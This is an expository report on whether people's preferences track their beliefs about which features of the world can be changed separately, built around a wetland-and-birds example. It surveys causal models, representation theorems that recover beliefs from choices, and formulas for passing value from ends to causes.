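# Do preferences follow beliefs about which features of the world can be changed separately?

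## What the claim says and what would count for or against it

One proposal about human choice is that what people value depends on which features of the world they think someone could change without changing the rest, and that people work out their values and tradeoffs by imagining such changes in a mental model of causes and effects. A feature is any aspect of the world that can vary and that a person might care about, such as the area of a wetland or the number of birds in it. The proposal ties preferences to beliefs more tightly than textbook decision theory, which treats a person's beliefs about how the world works as separate from her preferences among outcomes and combines the two only in her choices.

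Suppose a woman offers to pay towards restoring a drained wetland in her town because she believes the wetland would sustain birds. She then hears of a trial on drained land nearby, where nest boxes sustained the birds equally well. If she wanted only the birds, she should now refuse to pay more for the wetland than the boxes would cost. Once somebody has put up the boxes, the wetland would add no birds, and her offer should drop to nothing. If she still offers part of the money, she wanted something else from the wetland, perhaps the wetland itself. If her offer never changes, her belief about the birds was probably not the reason for it, even if she thought it was.

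### Causal models, interventions and modularity

The woman's beliefs about the site form a small causal model, which is a set of features and a rule for how each one depends on its direct causes. The area of the wetland depends on rainfall and on the drainage ditch. Before the trial, her rule for the number of birds included only the wetland. After the trial, it might be "as many as the wetland can support or as many as the boxes can support, whichever is larger".

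Philosophers and computer scientists write such rules as structural equations. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, gives a bet on a coin as an example:

W := B × H

B is 1 if you bet on heads, H is 1 if the coin lands heads, and W is 1 if you win the money, which happens only when B and H are both 1. The sign ":=" means that the bet and the coin determine the winnings, not the reverse. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) gives a fuller definition, which adds outside influences that vary independently of one another, each with its own probabilities. Once those influences have values, applying the rules in order gives the value of everything else. In the wetland case, rainfall would be an outside influence.

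An intervention, written do(X = x), sets a feature to a value from outside. It cuts the feature off from its usual causes and leaves every other rule as it was. This differs from seeing that the feature has that value. Suppose heavy rain fills the wetland and also brings out insects, which the birds eat. If the woman walks past and sees the wetland full, she can infer a wet year, and so plenty of insects and more birds than the water alone would attract. If a contractor has filled it with a pump, she can infer nothing about the rain. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) applies the same device to changes that a person only imagines. The person sets the feature inside her own model of the world and does not revise her beliefs about what normally causes it.

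All this assumes that the causal model is modular, meaning that each rule can be changed or overridden without changing the others. The pump overrides the rule for the wetland and leaves the rule for the birds unchanged. In *Modularity*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright describes the condition roughly as each effect having a cause of its own, and she says that not all causal systems meet it.

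### What one can imagine separately and what one can change separately

Modularity is a much weaker condition than every feature being changeable on its own. Two features are separately changeable when some available action changes one without changing the other. Because the woman's model is modular, she can override two rules at once and imagine a restored wetland with no birds. But nobody in the town can bring that about by digging, because before the nest boxes go up, any digging that restores the wetland also brings back the birds. The wetland therefore can't be changed on its own, though the town can have birds without a wetland by putting up nest boxes.

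Whether two features can be changed separately also depends on what surrounds them. John Wentworth's post *Is Causality in the Map or the Territory?* gives an example from electronics. A resistor carries one milliamp of current with a drop of one volt across it. If its supply holds the voltage fixed, swapping in a different resistor changes only the current, but if the supply holds the current fixed, the same swap changes only the voltage. The readings before the swap are identical in both cases, so an engineer can't tell from them which quantity she can change by itself. Similarly, once nest boxes are up, the town can drain or flood the wetland without changing the number of birds.

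A combination of actions can sometimes change one feature alone when no single action could. For example, the town could restore the wetland and hire someone to scare off the birds, so that only the wetland changes. With enough ingenuity, almost any two features can be changed separately this way, so an experimenter has to decide in advance which actions count as available.

The proposal can be tested if "can be changed separately" refers to what people can change through available actions. It then implies that a person who believes a wetland and its birds can only survive or disappear together has no separate preference between them, and an experiment could find this to be false. If the phrase refers instead to what people can change separately in imagination, the proposal rules nothing out, because in a modular model that includes every feature.

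### Ends, derived values and tradeoffs

An end is something a person values for its own sake. EA Forum's *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value* draws the usual contrast with the value a thing has because of its effects. Because the question here is about belief, derived value means the value a feature has because of what a person believes it brings about, whether or not she is right. De Font-Reaulx's example is Miriam, who values being vaccinated against flu because she does not want flu. If she believed she was already immune, she would place almost no value on vaccination, though she would dislike flu as much as ever. A feature can have both kinds of value, and in de Font-Reaulx's account its total value is their sum.

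One way to tell whether a person wants something for its own sake or for the sake of something else is to ask what she would want if the usual consequences didn't follow. For example, she could be asked whether she would pay for a wetland if the birds were coming anyway. *research notes oct 2024* (2024) sets this as a design problem for a program that interviews people about their goals, which should represent the goals as a network and use counterfactual questions to tell the two kinds apart.

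A tradeoff is how much of one feature a person will give up for a given gain in another. The woman's offer of money is a tradeoff. So is the number of hectares of wetland she would sacrifice for ten more pairs of birds, but she doesn't have to settle that number before the trial, because no option offers more of one and less of the other. A neighbour who cares only about birds, another who cares only about the wetland and a third who cares about both could all make the same offer to the restoration fund. De Font-Reaulx illustrates a related difficulty with a man who takes a can of anchovies off a shelf. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell whether he wants anchovies or has misread the label and believes he is getting the tuna he wants.

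The woman may nonetheless have a tradeoff between hectares and birds before anyone asks her, depending partly on how we define values. De Font-Reaulx defines a person's values by how she would judge outcomes if she encountered them, including outcomes she has never thought of. By that definition, the woman already has the tradeoff but has had no occasion to show it. Someone who thinks that people form such preferences only when a choice forces them to would say that she doesn't have one yet. Much of the difficulty in testing the proposal comes from this disagreement.

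### Three strengths of the claim

The proposal mixes at least three claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others. The names used for them below are specific to this report.

- **The weight claim:** how much a feature counts in choice changes when beliefs about its effects change.
- **The feature claim:** which features a person values separately at all matches which ones she believes to be separately changeable.
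- **The simulation claim:** judgements of value and tradeoff choices both come from counterfactual simulation in the same causal model. Counterfactual simulation means working out what would happen under an imagined change by running a mental model of the situation with that change made.

The weight claim is close to common sense, and anyone who accepts that people choose means for the sake of ends should expect it to hold at least sometimes. The open questions are how reliably people do this and whether they respond to beliefs about causes in particular or to any association. The claim also needs a richer description of a person than economists usually give. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much a person prefers them. As de Font-Reaulx points out, such numbers cannot represent that she wants one thing because of another, so they can show that the woman's offer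 fell but not why.

The feature claim is far bolder. To value two features separately is to have a definite tradeoff between them, and the claim can fail in either direction. A person may have a firm tradeoff between features she thinks can't be changed separately, or she may have no idea how to trade off features she knows she could change one at a time. The claim covers only features she cares about, so most people's indifference to where a pebble lies doesn't count against it, even though they could move the pebble without moving anything else. A harder case is that people care whether a friend who has died was in pain, separately from caring that the friend died, though no action available now can change either fact. A defender would have to let "available" include actions that someone could once have taken, and then say how far that broader meaning extends.

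The simulation claim is about mechanism, and the weight claim could be true even if it is false. A person might learn that nest boxes work and lower the weight they attach to "wetland" without imagining a wetland. The simulation claim also needs to specify what people simulate. *Modal Prospection*, which draws on surveys of lay people and philosophers, proposes that people have a "self simulator" and learn about their own preferences by observing or simulating their own choices. In that case, the woman would be modeling her own choice rather than the marsh, and a person could be good at modeling one and poor at modeling the other.

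Parts of the proposal appear in earlier work. The idea that one thing can get its value from another goes back at least to David Hume, who in 1751 imagined asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to keep his health, and he wants health because sickness is painful. He can give no reason for hating pain, which is "an ultimate end, and is never referred to any other object". De Font-Reaulx quotes this passage and gives a modern version, in which a person uses a causal model to compute derived values from more basic ones. He wants machines to be able to infer human values they have never seen anyone act on. He does not go as far as the feature claim, since in his account ends have an intrinsic value that does not come from the causal model. Stuart Armstrong's post *Partial preferences and models* comes closer in one respect, because it describes every possible world by the values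 of many variables and attaches preferences to partial models that cover only some of them. The feature claim adds a condition on which variables those are. Armstrong has since marked his version obsolete.

### The rival accounts

Hume is both the proposal's oldest ancestor and its oldest opponent. On the Humean view, beliefs guide a person towards her ends but do not determine what those ends are. A Humean accepts the weight claim for derived values, so a falling offer for the wetland is no evidence against him. He rejects the feature claim because he sees no reason why learning that two things can be changed separately should create a new end. *Human decision processes are not well factored*, from the AI company Conjecture, takes the opposite side. It argues that a model that keeps values, beliefs and decision-making separate needs another correction for every bias psychologists find, and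 proposes instead that the three are entangled, so that a change in belief can change values and the reverse. The need for so many corrections is a fair reason to doubt the separation, but it does not show that causal beliefs in particular change values, as the feature claim requires.

On another account, people construct preferences on the spot from cues such as the wording of a question, the order of the options or whatever came up last. The woman's offer might then fall because the words "nest boxes" made her think about cheap solutions, without her causal model affecting her offer.

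Or she may have a stored value. Years of school trips and nature programmes have left her with the sense that wetlands are good, and she retrieves it when the fund-raiser calls. The stored value may well have come from causal reasoning once, but she does not repeat the reasoning. De Font-Reaulx cites a large body of neuroscience in favour of the view that brains compute expected values, but this is not yet evidence for simulation rather than stored values, because a brain could build up expected values from past experience and look them up later.

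The last rival explanation is that values shape causal beliefs. This can be reasonable, as when people choose what to put in their models according to what they need to decide. *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* begins from the fact that any usable causal model leaves things out. An epidemiologist may record only whether a person smokes, and ignore her blood type and how many cigarettes she smokes a day. Values can also shape beliefs through wishful thinking, as when a woman who loves wetlands comes to believe that birds cannot do without them. Either way, the features people value separately will tend to match the ones they represent separately. We would expect the same match if the feature claim were true, so finding it in a survey would not show whether the values or the beliefs came first.

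### Three tests

The most direct test is to change a causal belief and see whether the weights change. An experimenter could put up the nest boxes, tell one group that they work and another that they do not, and compare what each will pay for the wetland. If cues alone drive the answers, both groups should shift by similar amounts, because both have heard about nest boxes. If the weight claim is right, only the group that believes the boxes work should lower its offer. News about why the wetland dried out is a useful control. It concerns the wetland's causes, so it should not change the offer as long as it carries no information about effects or costs.

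Even a clean shift has to be interpreted carefully, because facts can change a person's view of her own values without changing her beliefs about effects. David Lorell, in online comments about values and reward, treats values as hidden causes of the reward a person feels. Someone who recoils from escamoles, a dish made from ants, might conclude that she does not value eating them. If she then realises that she has a built-in aversion to ants in the mouth, the aversion explains much of the recoil, so she has less reason to conclude this. Her beliefs about the effects of eating the dish have not changed. An experimenter testing the weight claim therefore has to check whether beliefs about effects moved, and by how much. One way is to ask people. Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove that an observer could also, in principle, recover a person's causal model, probabilities and utilities from her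 preferences over interventions, if those preferences satisfy certain axioms.

Testing the feature claim requires a different experiment. Researchers would find people who believe that two features are inseparable, show them an action that separates the two, and see whether a separate preference appears. Before she hears of the trial, the woman should be unable to say how many hectares she would give up for ten pairs of birds, and afterwards she should be able to. But the latent preference described above would produce the same result if she had no use for the answer earlier. One remedy is to ask her about the tradeoff as pure fantasy before she hears of the trial. If she answers readily, and gives the same answer after she learns that the separation is possible, then she had the preference before she had the belief, which counts against the feature claim. If she struggles to answer at first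 and then settles on a stable figure, the claim gains some support, though the fantasy question may itself have taught her to think of the two features separately.

An experimenter can test the simulation claim by disrupting simulation, for instance by occupying people's imagination with another task, and checking whether value judgements and tradeoff choices both get worse. Responses about familiar goods should be largely unaffected if people retrieve stored values for them. A joint decline is weak evidence by itself, because tiredness or distraction would also impair both tasks. The two would also decline together if people based their tradeoffs on their value judgements, however they had formed those judgements. Matching errors would be stronger evidence. If a woman underestimates how many birds a wetland supports, and her rating of the wetland and her exchange rate between hectares and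 nest boxes are both too low by the amount this mistake implies, it is hard to explain both errors without a shared causal model.

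## Theorems that recover a causal model from preferences

An experimenter can try to infer the woman's beliefs about the wetland and its birds from her choices instead of asking her. Decision theorists study such inferences with representation theorems, which show that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules, called axioms, chooses as if she were maximising some quantity built out of beliefs and desires. Leonard Savage proved the best-known one in 1954. He considered preferences among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. He showed that anyone who satisfies his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, using a single set of probabilities for the states and a single scale of utility for the outcomes. Savage's acts contain no causal reasoning, because whoever sets up the problem specifies in advance what each act leads to in each state.

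### Preferences over interventions

In *Subjective Causality*, Halpern and Piermont (2024) leave that reasoning to the decision maker, who compares interventions and must work out what else each one would change. Actions can set any feature except outside influences, which no action can alter. The simplest actions fix one or more features at chosen values, as in do(wetland = restored), and one action sets nothing. Conditional actions have the form "if φ then A else B", where φ is a statement about how things stand before anyone acts. For any two actions, the decision maker must prefer one or be indifferent.

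The conference version of the work, Halpern and Piermont's *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, uses the US Federal Reserve as an example. A high interest rate keeps inflation low, but it reduces employment if growth is low. High employment adds 2 to the bank's utility, and high inflation subtracts 1. If growth is high, a high rate therefore yields 2 and a low rate yields 1. If growth is low, a high rate yields 0 and a low rate yields 1. If q is the probability of high growth, the expected utility is 2q for the high rate and 1 for the low rate, so the bank should choose the high rate if q is above one half. The conditional action "high if growth is high, else low" has an expected utility of 1 + q, which is at least as good as either.

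That calculation starts from a causal model and arrives at preferences. The theorem goes the other way, and most of its axioms rely on one trick for reading a causal belief off an indifference. Suppose the woman is indifferent between restoring the wetland and restoring it while also setting the number of birds to ten pairs. The extra step is worth nothing to her, so she chooses as if the wetland alone would bring ten pairs. Call a complete list of values for all the features a world, and write

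do(Y = y) ⇝ (X = x) in w

when she is indifferent between "if w then do(Y = y, X = x)" and "if w then do(Y = y)". The five axioms are then:

- Cancellation: take two lists of actions, A₁ … Aₙ and B₁ … Bₙ, that prescribe the same interventions in every world, counting repeats. If Aᵢ is at least as good as Bᵢ for every i below n, then Bₙ is at least as good as Aₙ. For example, someone who likes "dig only in a wet year" at least as much as "dig" must like "do nothing" at least as much as "dig only in a dry year".
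- Model uniqueness: for each setting c of the outside influences, she treats at most one world containing c as possible. (She treats a world as impossible if she is indifferent between all actions that apply only there.) Once she knew the outside influences, she would know everything else.
- Definiteness: for every w, every do(Y = y) and every other changeable feature X, there is some x such that do(Y = y) ⇝ (X = x) in w.
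- Centeredness: if Y and X already have the values y and x in w, then do(Y = y) ⇝ (X = x) in w. Setting a feature to the value it already has changes nothing.
- Recursivity: Y affects X if adding some do(Y = y) to an intervention alters which values of X pass the indifference test. No chain of such effects leads back to its starting point.

Write w(A, c) for the world that results from action A when the outside influences have the values c. Halpern and Piermont prove that preferences satisfy the five axioms if and only if there are a causal model, a probability p over the outside influences and a utility u over worlds such that A is at least as good as B exactly when

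∑ p(c) · u(w(A, c)) ≥ ∑ p(c) · u(w(B, c)),

where both sums run over all c. Cancellation supplies the probability and the utility, by a method from earlier work. The other axioms let them rank worlds by closeness to the actual one, so that the result of do(Y = y) is the closest world in which Y is y, and they then convert the ranking into equations.

More than one causal model may fit the same preferences. If the woman doesn't care about frogs, and thinks frogs affect nothing she does care about, we can't tell from her choices whether she believes the wetland would sustain them. Halpern and Piermont exclude such cases with a stronger version of definiteness, in which exactly one value x passes the test. They prove that the causal model is then unique.

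The stronger axiom is demanding because it requires a person to care about every changeable feature even with all the others held fixed. A woman who wants the wetland only for its birds violates it, because once the number of birds is fixed, she is indifferent between a full wetland and a dry one. The theorem therefore assumes something close to separate valuing to guarantee a unique model, so it can't be evidence for separate valuing. The woman also appears to be a counterexample to Halpern and Piermont's claim that the axiom is necessary as well as sufficient for uniqueness. If wetland and birds are the only changeable features, her willingness to restore the wetland shows that she thinks the birds depend on it, and the ban on cycles rules out the wetland depending on the birds.

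Their uniqueness result covers the causal model but not the probabilities. Utility depends on the whole world, including outside influences such as growth, so an observer can double the relative probability of high growth, halve all the utilities that go with it, and predict the same choices. He can't tell whether the bankers think high growth is likely or think the economy matters more when growth is high, unless he assumes that they care only about jobs and inflation.

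The axioms don't allow doubt about the causal model, but Halpern and Piermont show how to represent it by adding an outside influence that acts as a switch. The rule for birds might be "wetland × switch", where the switch is 1 if wetlands sustain birds and 0 if they don't. The strength of the woman's causal belief is then the probability she assigns to the switch being 1, and choices alone don't determine that probability either.

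### Bets and records

Paying people in money is one way to separate beliefs from desires. In Schenone's *Causality* (2017), the agent first chooses which features to set and at what values, then bets on the features left alone. In Schenone's example, an analyst, Alex, studies the ability, education and lifetime earnings of a Mr Kane. Alex might bet that Kane will earn more than $100,000 a year, either after seeing that Kane chose to go to college or after forcing him to go. Alex can use Kane's choice as evidence about his ability only in the first case.

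Schenone uses bets of the second kind to define a cause. Alex treats education as a cause of earnings if Alex's beliefs about earnings differ between two policies that set education at different levels, hold ability at the same level and do not set earnings. Because the definition holds everything else fixed, it picks out direct causes. Schenone's axioms require, roughly, that the features be logically independent and that a feature's causes be the closest sources of information about it. From these he derives a unique graph with an arrow from each cause to its effect. The bets show how likely Alex thinks high earnings are, but not whether Alex wants Kane to have them.

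In *Subjective Causality in Choice*, Ellis and Thysen (2021) vary the evidence instead. Their agent learns from records of past cases but interprets them with her own fixed causal graph. In their example, a doctor treating Alzheimer's disease has simulated records of 80 patients, who may have either or both of two kinds of deposit in the brain, plaques and tangles. The share of patients who are healthy is 60 per cent among those with neither, 70 per cent with plaques only, 20 per cent with tangles only and 30 per cent with both. A quarter of the patients without plaques have tangles, compared with three quarters of those with plaques. There are two treatments, one that almost always clears plaques and one that almost always leaves them.

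A doctor who believes tangles are a consequence of treatment expects the plaque-clearing treatment to leave 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50 per cent of patients healthy, and the other to leave 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 40 per cent healthy. Another doctor believes the tangles came first and influenced which treatment each patient got. She uses the overall rate of tangles, one half, in both calculations, so she gets 40 per cent for the plaque-clearing treatment and 50 per cent for the other. The two doctors therefore prescribe different treatments, even though they have read the same records and want the same thing.

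An analyst who can alter the records can find out which doctor he is dealing with. Suppose he makes plaques statistically unrelated to everything else. If the doctor is then always indifferent between the treatments, every causal route she believes in from treatment to outcome runs through plaques. Ellis and Thysen prove that such choices reveal the outcome she cares about, the features she regards as confounders (here, influences on both past treatment and something it affects) and the shortest causal chains from treatments and confounders to the outcome. They don't reveal longer chains that add nothing to her predictions. For example, a doctor who thinks plaques do some of their harm by causing tangles makes the same choices as one who thinks all the harm is direct.

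The agent in this model cares about a single outcome, so the basic model doesn't describe how much of one valued feature a person would give up for another. Ellis and Thysen can extend their results to several outcomes if there is a direct causal link between each pair, and they leave other cases open.

Daniel Dewey addressed this problem in 2012 in *A Representation Theorem for Decisions about Causal Models*, published in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. Halpern and Piermont do not cite it, and they believe they are the first to study causal decisions with structural equations.

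### Finding a belief from a change of treatment

A single choice reveals an agent's belief only roughly, because many beliefs would lead to the same choice. An observer learns more by gradually changing the circumstances until the agent chooses differently. Levine (2026) explains this method in *Math for AI Safety* with an agent who must choose between two treatments without knowing the condition that determines which one works.

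Suppose an experimenter infects a share α of a group of mice with strain 1 and the rest with strain 2. A vet knows α but can't tell the strains apart, and she has to give the whole group the same drug. Drug A works only on strain 1 and drug B only on strain 2. Everyone agrees that B cures 60 per cent of the mice with strain 2. The experimenter wants to know a, the proportion of strain 1 mice that the vet believes A would cure. If she counts all cures equally, A is worth α × a to her and B is worth (1 − α) × 0.6. She chooses B when α is small, and as the experimenter raises α she switches to A at the point α* where the two are equal:

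α* × a = (1 − α*) × 0.6

If she switches at α* = 0.4, then a = 0.36 / 0.4 = 0.9. The experimenter has learned, without asking her about the drug, that she believes A cures 90 per cent of strain 1 mice.

He could do this only because he knew what she wanted. Suppose instead that B leaves the mice it cures deaf, and that the vet values such a cure at two thirds of a full one. B is now worth (1 − α) × 0.4, and the same switch at 0.4 implies that a is only 0.6. Levine points out more generally that the same behaviour fits many combinations of a causal model and a goal.

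Changes in the switch point are easier to interpret. Say the vet reads that strain 1 is becoming resistant to A and now switches at 0.5.

| Switch point | Believed cure rate of A, if all cures count equally | Believed cure rate of A, if a cure by B counts two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, before the news | 90% | 60% |
| 0.5, after the news | 60% | 40% |

On either assumption, her estimate has fallen by a third. An experimenter who doesn't know a person's values can therefore still measure the proportional change in her belief, as long as her values stay the same. If they change, his measurement can be badly wrong. A vet who always believed that A cures 60 per cent, and who stops minding about deafness, also moves from 0.4 to 0.5, although her belief about A hasn't changed.

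This is the best support the theorems give to the weight claim. If someone who maximises expected utility comes to believe that A has a smaller effect, A must carry less weight in her preferences, and we can infer how much less from her choices. Only experiments can establish whether real people behave this way.

### Agents that succeed when mechanisms change

A person can satisfy all of Halpern and Piermont's axioms and still be wrong about the world. For example, she might be sure that wetlands repel birds and choose consistently with that belief. A second group of theorems assumes that an agent succeeds, instead of assuming that its choices are consistent, and recovers the real causal structure of the agent's surroundings, which may differ from the structure the agent believes in.

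In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent who is told that some mechanism has changed and must choose well without any practice in the new conditions. The changes include setting any feature to a fixed value, transforming its value in some other way, and randomly mixing such changes. They measure failure by regret, the amount by which the agent's expected utility falls short of the best possible. If the agent has no regret under any of these changes, its choices determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every feature that influences its utility, except in cases where effects happen to cancel exactly. If its regret is small, the errors in the recovered model are at most roughly proportional to the regret, though weak causal links may be lost.

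The proof repeats the vet's experiment many times. Each repetition varies the proportions in which two interventions are mixed, finds the proportion at which the best action changes, and uses it to solve for one probability. As in the vet's experiment, the experimenter must know the agent's utility. Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision does not affect the other features that determine its utility, as when a doctor assesses a patient's risk without treating her. They expect the result to hold more widely.

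Their own example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have already had some treatment. To keep assessing risk accurately from the first day, she has to know how that treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. Levine's contrasting example is a thermostat. If someone wires it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it increases the cooling as the room gets colder. With the heater, it had kept the room warm without any part that tracked how its output affected the temperature.

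A change of goals demands less causal knowledge than a change of mechanisms. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that pursue many different goals in surroundings that stay the same. Suppose an agent can manage any goal made up of as many as n steps, with at least a fraction 1 − δ of the best possible chance of success. Its choices then determine the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

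√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For an event with a probability of one half and goals of 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 if the agent is perfect, and at most 0.2 if its chance of success is only a quarter of the best possible. Richens and colleagues prove that no such recovery is possible for agents that care only about the immediate result of their actions. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings, and shows that a narrower range of goals is enough.

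These agents don't need to know which of two simultaneous features causes the other. If digging always restores the wetland and the birds together, the town can achieve everything digging makes possible without knowing whether the birds depend on the wetland or on the digging. It would need to know only if somebody might interfere with the wetland or the birds separately. So people's beliefs about which features are separate might depend on the changes they expect to face, but this doesn't show whether their values do too.

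None of these theorems bears on the simulation claim, which is about mechanism. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that an agent's choices contain the information in a model, not that the agent uses a model to plan. We can infer even less from representation theorems because, as Richens and colleagues point out, it may be possible to fit a set of beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts purely at random.

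### What the axioms assume about values

Unlike the feature claim, Halpern and Piermont's theorem doesn't link the features a person values separately to those she believes can be changed separately. One woman's utility might be the number of birds, while another's might be the number of birds that live in a wetland, so that birds in nest boxes are worth nothing to her. Both women can have the same causal model and satisfy every axiom. The theorem doesn't even require utility to be a sum of separate amounts for separate features. Richens and Everitt's results support the same conclusion, since they show that a correct causal model lets an agent find the best action for any utility function over the features in the model.

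The theorem also can't represent the situation that the feature claim predicts, in which the woman has no definite tradeoff between wetland and birds until she hears about nest boxes. Halpern and Piermont assume, before imposing any axioms, that she can compare any two interventions, including one that restores the wetland without birds and one that brings birds without a wetland. The theorem doesn't apply to her if she can't compare these two. If she can, while still believing that nobody could carry out either one, she is a counterexample to the feature claim.

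The theorem comes near the claim only for outside influences. The woman may love rain for its own sake, but no action changes the rain, so adding any fixed amount to the utility of every rainy world leaves all her preferences between actions unchanged. An observer could therefore never discover this love of rain from her choices. Whether she still has it depends on what we mean by a value. She does on de Font-Reaulx's definition, which is based on how she would judge outcomes if she met them. Someone who thinks that a preference exists only if it could affect some available choice would say she doesn't. They would get a version of the feature claim from that view of preference, not from the theorem.

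It is also far from clear that people are consistent enough for the theorems to apply to them. With only ten yes-or-no features, there are 59,049 simple interventions, since each feature can be set to yes, set to no or left as it is. The axioms cover all of these and every conditional action built from them. Schenone proposes his axioms as rules for an analyst's statistical model and regards whether people obey them as beside the point. He grants that his set-up may be hard to test on people in a laboratory. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, that economists' work on people who interpret data through mistaken causal models has remained largely theoretical. Psychologists have done many more experiments, but have focused more on how people learn the true structure than on what they do when they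 have it wrong.

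## How value passes from ends to causes, and when it can be added up

Representation theorems attach utility to whole worlds, so they don't show how much of the woman's offer for the wetland comes from the birds. De Font-Reaulx proposes a formula that separates the two. If V(o) is the total value a person gives to an outcome o, then

V(o) = r(o) + ∑ Impact(o, xᵢ),

where r(o) is the value o has for its own sake and the sum runs over the outcomes x₁ … xₙ that she believes o affects. Impact(o, x) is the value she expects from x if o happens, minus the value she expects from x if o doesn't happen. Writing ¬ for "not":

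Impact(o, x) = [V(x)P(x | o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | o)] − [V(x)P(x | ¬o) + V(¬x)P(¬x | ¬o)]

Since x either happens or doesn't, this simplifies to

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(¬x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | ¬o)],

which is how much she cares whether x happens, multiplied by the difference o makes to its probability.

### The wetland in numbers

Suppose thriving birds are worth 100 to the woman, failing birds are worth 0, and the wetland in itself is worth 10. Restoring it would raise the birds' chance of thriving from 0.2 to 0.7. Restoration is then worth 10 + 100 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 60. Once nest boxes keep the birds' chance of thriving at 0.7 with or without the wetland, restoration is worth 10 + 100 × (0.7 − 0.7) = 10.

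De Font-Reaulx contrasts his formula with the Bellman equation, which programs that learn from rewards use to calculate the total value of being in a given state. A restored site has a total expected value of 10 + 70 = 80 both before and after the boxes go up, but the boxes raise the value of leaving the site alone from 20 to 70. Her offer should follow the difference between the two states, which falls from 60 to 10, so it can't be worked out from the restored site's total alone.

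The probabilities in the formula can't be ordinary conditional ones. Suppose that half of all years are rainy, that the neglected site fills with water only in those years, and that rain also brings insects, which add 0.2 to the birds' chance whether the site is wet or dry. The chance is then 0.8 in a rainy year with a full wetland and 0.1 in a dry year without one. Calculating from the town's past records would give 10 + 100 × (0.8 − 0.1) = 80, but 20 of those points come from the insects, which digging doesn't bring. De Font-Reaulx therefore replaces o with do(o). He also replaces the conditional probability of x with the probability that x would happen if o did, because x can be likely given o without o causing it.

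### Counting one effect twice

Neither correction stops the formula from counting the same birds twice. Suppose the wetland helps the birds only by growing reeds for them to nest in, that reeds always grow there when it is wet and never when it is dry, and that she does not value reeds in themselves. The reeds are worth 100 × 0.5 = 50 to her because of the birds. The wetland affects both reeds and birds, so the formula values the wetland at 10 for itself, 50 for the reeds and another 50 for the birds, or 110 in all. If she notices that the reeds help by providing cover and adds cover to the chain in her model, the total rises to 210. Each extra link of this kind doubles the derived part of the value, although the site and her wishes have not changed.

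The error arises because Impact uses the total value of x, which already includes the value of everything x leads to. De Font-Reaulx's appendix has no rule against this. One remedy is to sum only over direct effects, which brings the wetland back to 60 in this case. But it fails if the wetland brings both reeds and insects and the birds need both. On a dry site, adding reeds alone would do nothing and adding insects alone would do nothing, so each would be worth 0 and the wetland would get no credit for the birds. A better remedy is to keep all the effects in the sum and count only what each is worth for its own sake:

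V(o) = r(o) + ∑ [r(xᵢ) − r(¬xᵢ)] × [P(xᵢ | do(o)) − P(xᵢ | do(¬o))]

Reeds, cover and insects now contribute nothing, the birds contribute 50, and restoration is worth 60 however finely she describes the chain.

Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, avoids double counting in a different way. He defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is there, u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y), and takes the total value of a situation to be the sum of what each feature adds given its direct effects. Thriving birds add 100, reeds add nothing once the birds are there, and the wetland adds 10 once the reeds are there. This method also makes it easy to see which values must change when causal beliefs change. In one example, a doctor values a patient's welfare at 100, relief of symptoms at 10 and a long hospital stay at −10, and is considering an antibiotic that can cause an adverse reaction.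 If another drug prevents the reaction, she has to reconsider only what the antibiotic itself adds, and the other three numbers stay the same. Vassend describes how a rational person would often revise her values, which may not be how people do it.

Decision analysts, who help organisations make complicated choices, have a simpler rule, which is to score options only on ends. Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* states this rule using the terms "fundamental objectives" for ends and "means objectives" for things that matter only for their effects. For an oil pipeline, following safety procedures helps to ensure sound construction, which prevents accidents, which saves lives. An engineer who gave each design points for all four would count the same lives several times. Means are still useful for thinking up better options. People need such prompts because, according to Keeney, they typically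 list only half of the values relevant to a decision that is important to them, and the ones they miss matter to them just as much.

Keeney includes revenue among the fundamental objectives of a pipeline decision, though the company presumably wants the money for something. The LessWrong post *Value focused thinking a chapter by chapter summary* explains that, in Keeney's framework, fundamental objectives belong to a particular decision, and the options considered should include every action that could affect them. A company choosing a pipeline route can stop at revenue, but one deciding how to spend its profits has to ask what the revenue is for. So the objectives that count as fundamental depend partly on what the company can change. This resembles the feature claim, but it concerns how to set out a decision, so the directors can stop treating revenue as fundamental without any change in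 what they want.

### What it takes for values to add up

The repaired formula adds the value of the wetland to the value of the birds, and not everyone's values allow this. Decision theorists distinguish several conditions, which become stricter down the list:

- Preferential independence: a group of features is preferentially independent of the rest if a person ranks combinations of those features in the same order wherever the rest are held fixed.
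- Utility independence: the same holds for gambles over those features, and not only for sure outcomes.
- Additive independence: her ranking of gambles depends only on how likely each level of each feature is, and not on which levels come together.

The third condition holds exactly when her utility is additive, so that u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ), where each uᵢ scores one feature and each kᵢ is a weight. *Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* (Keeney, 1971) introduced utility independence and treated additive utility as a special case. Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the whole scheme in a 1976 textbook.

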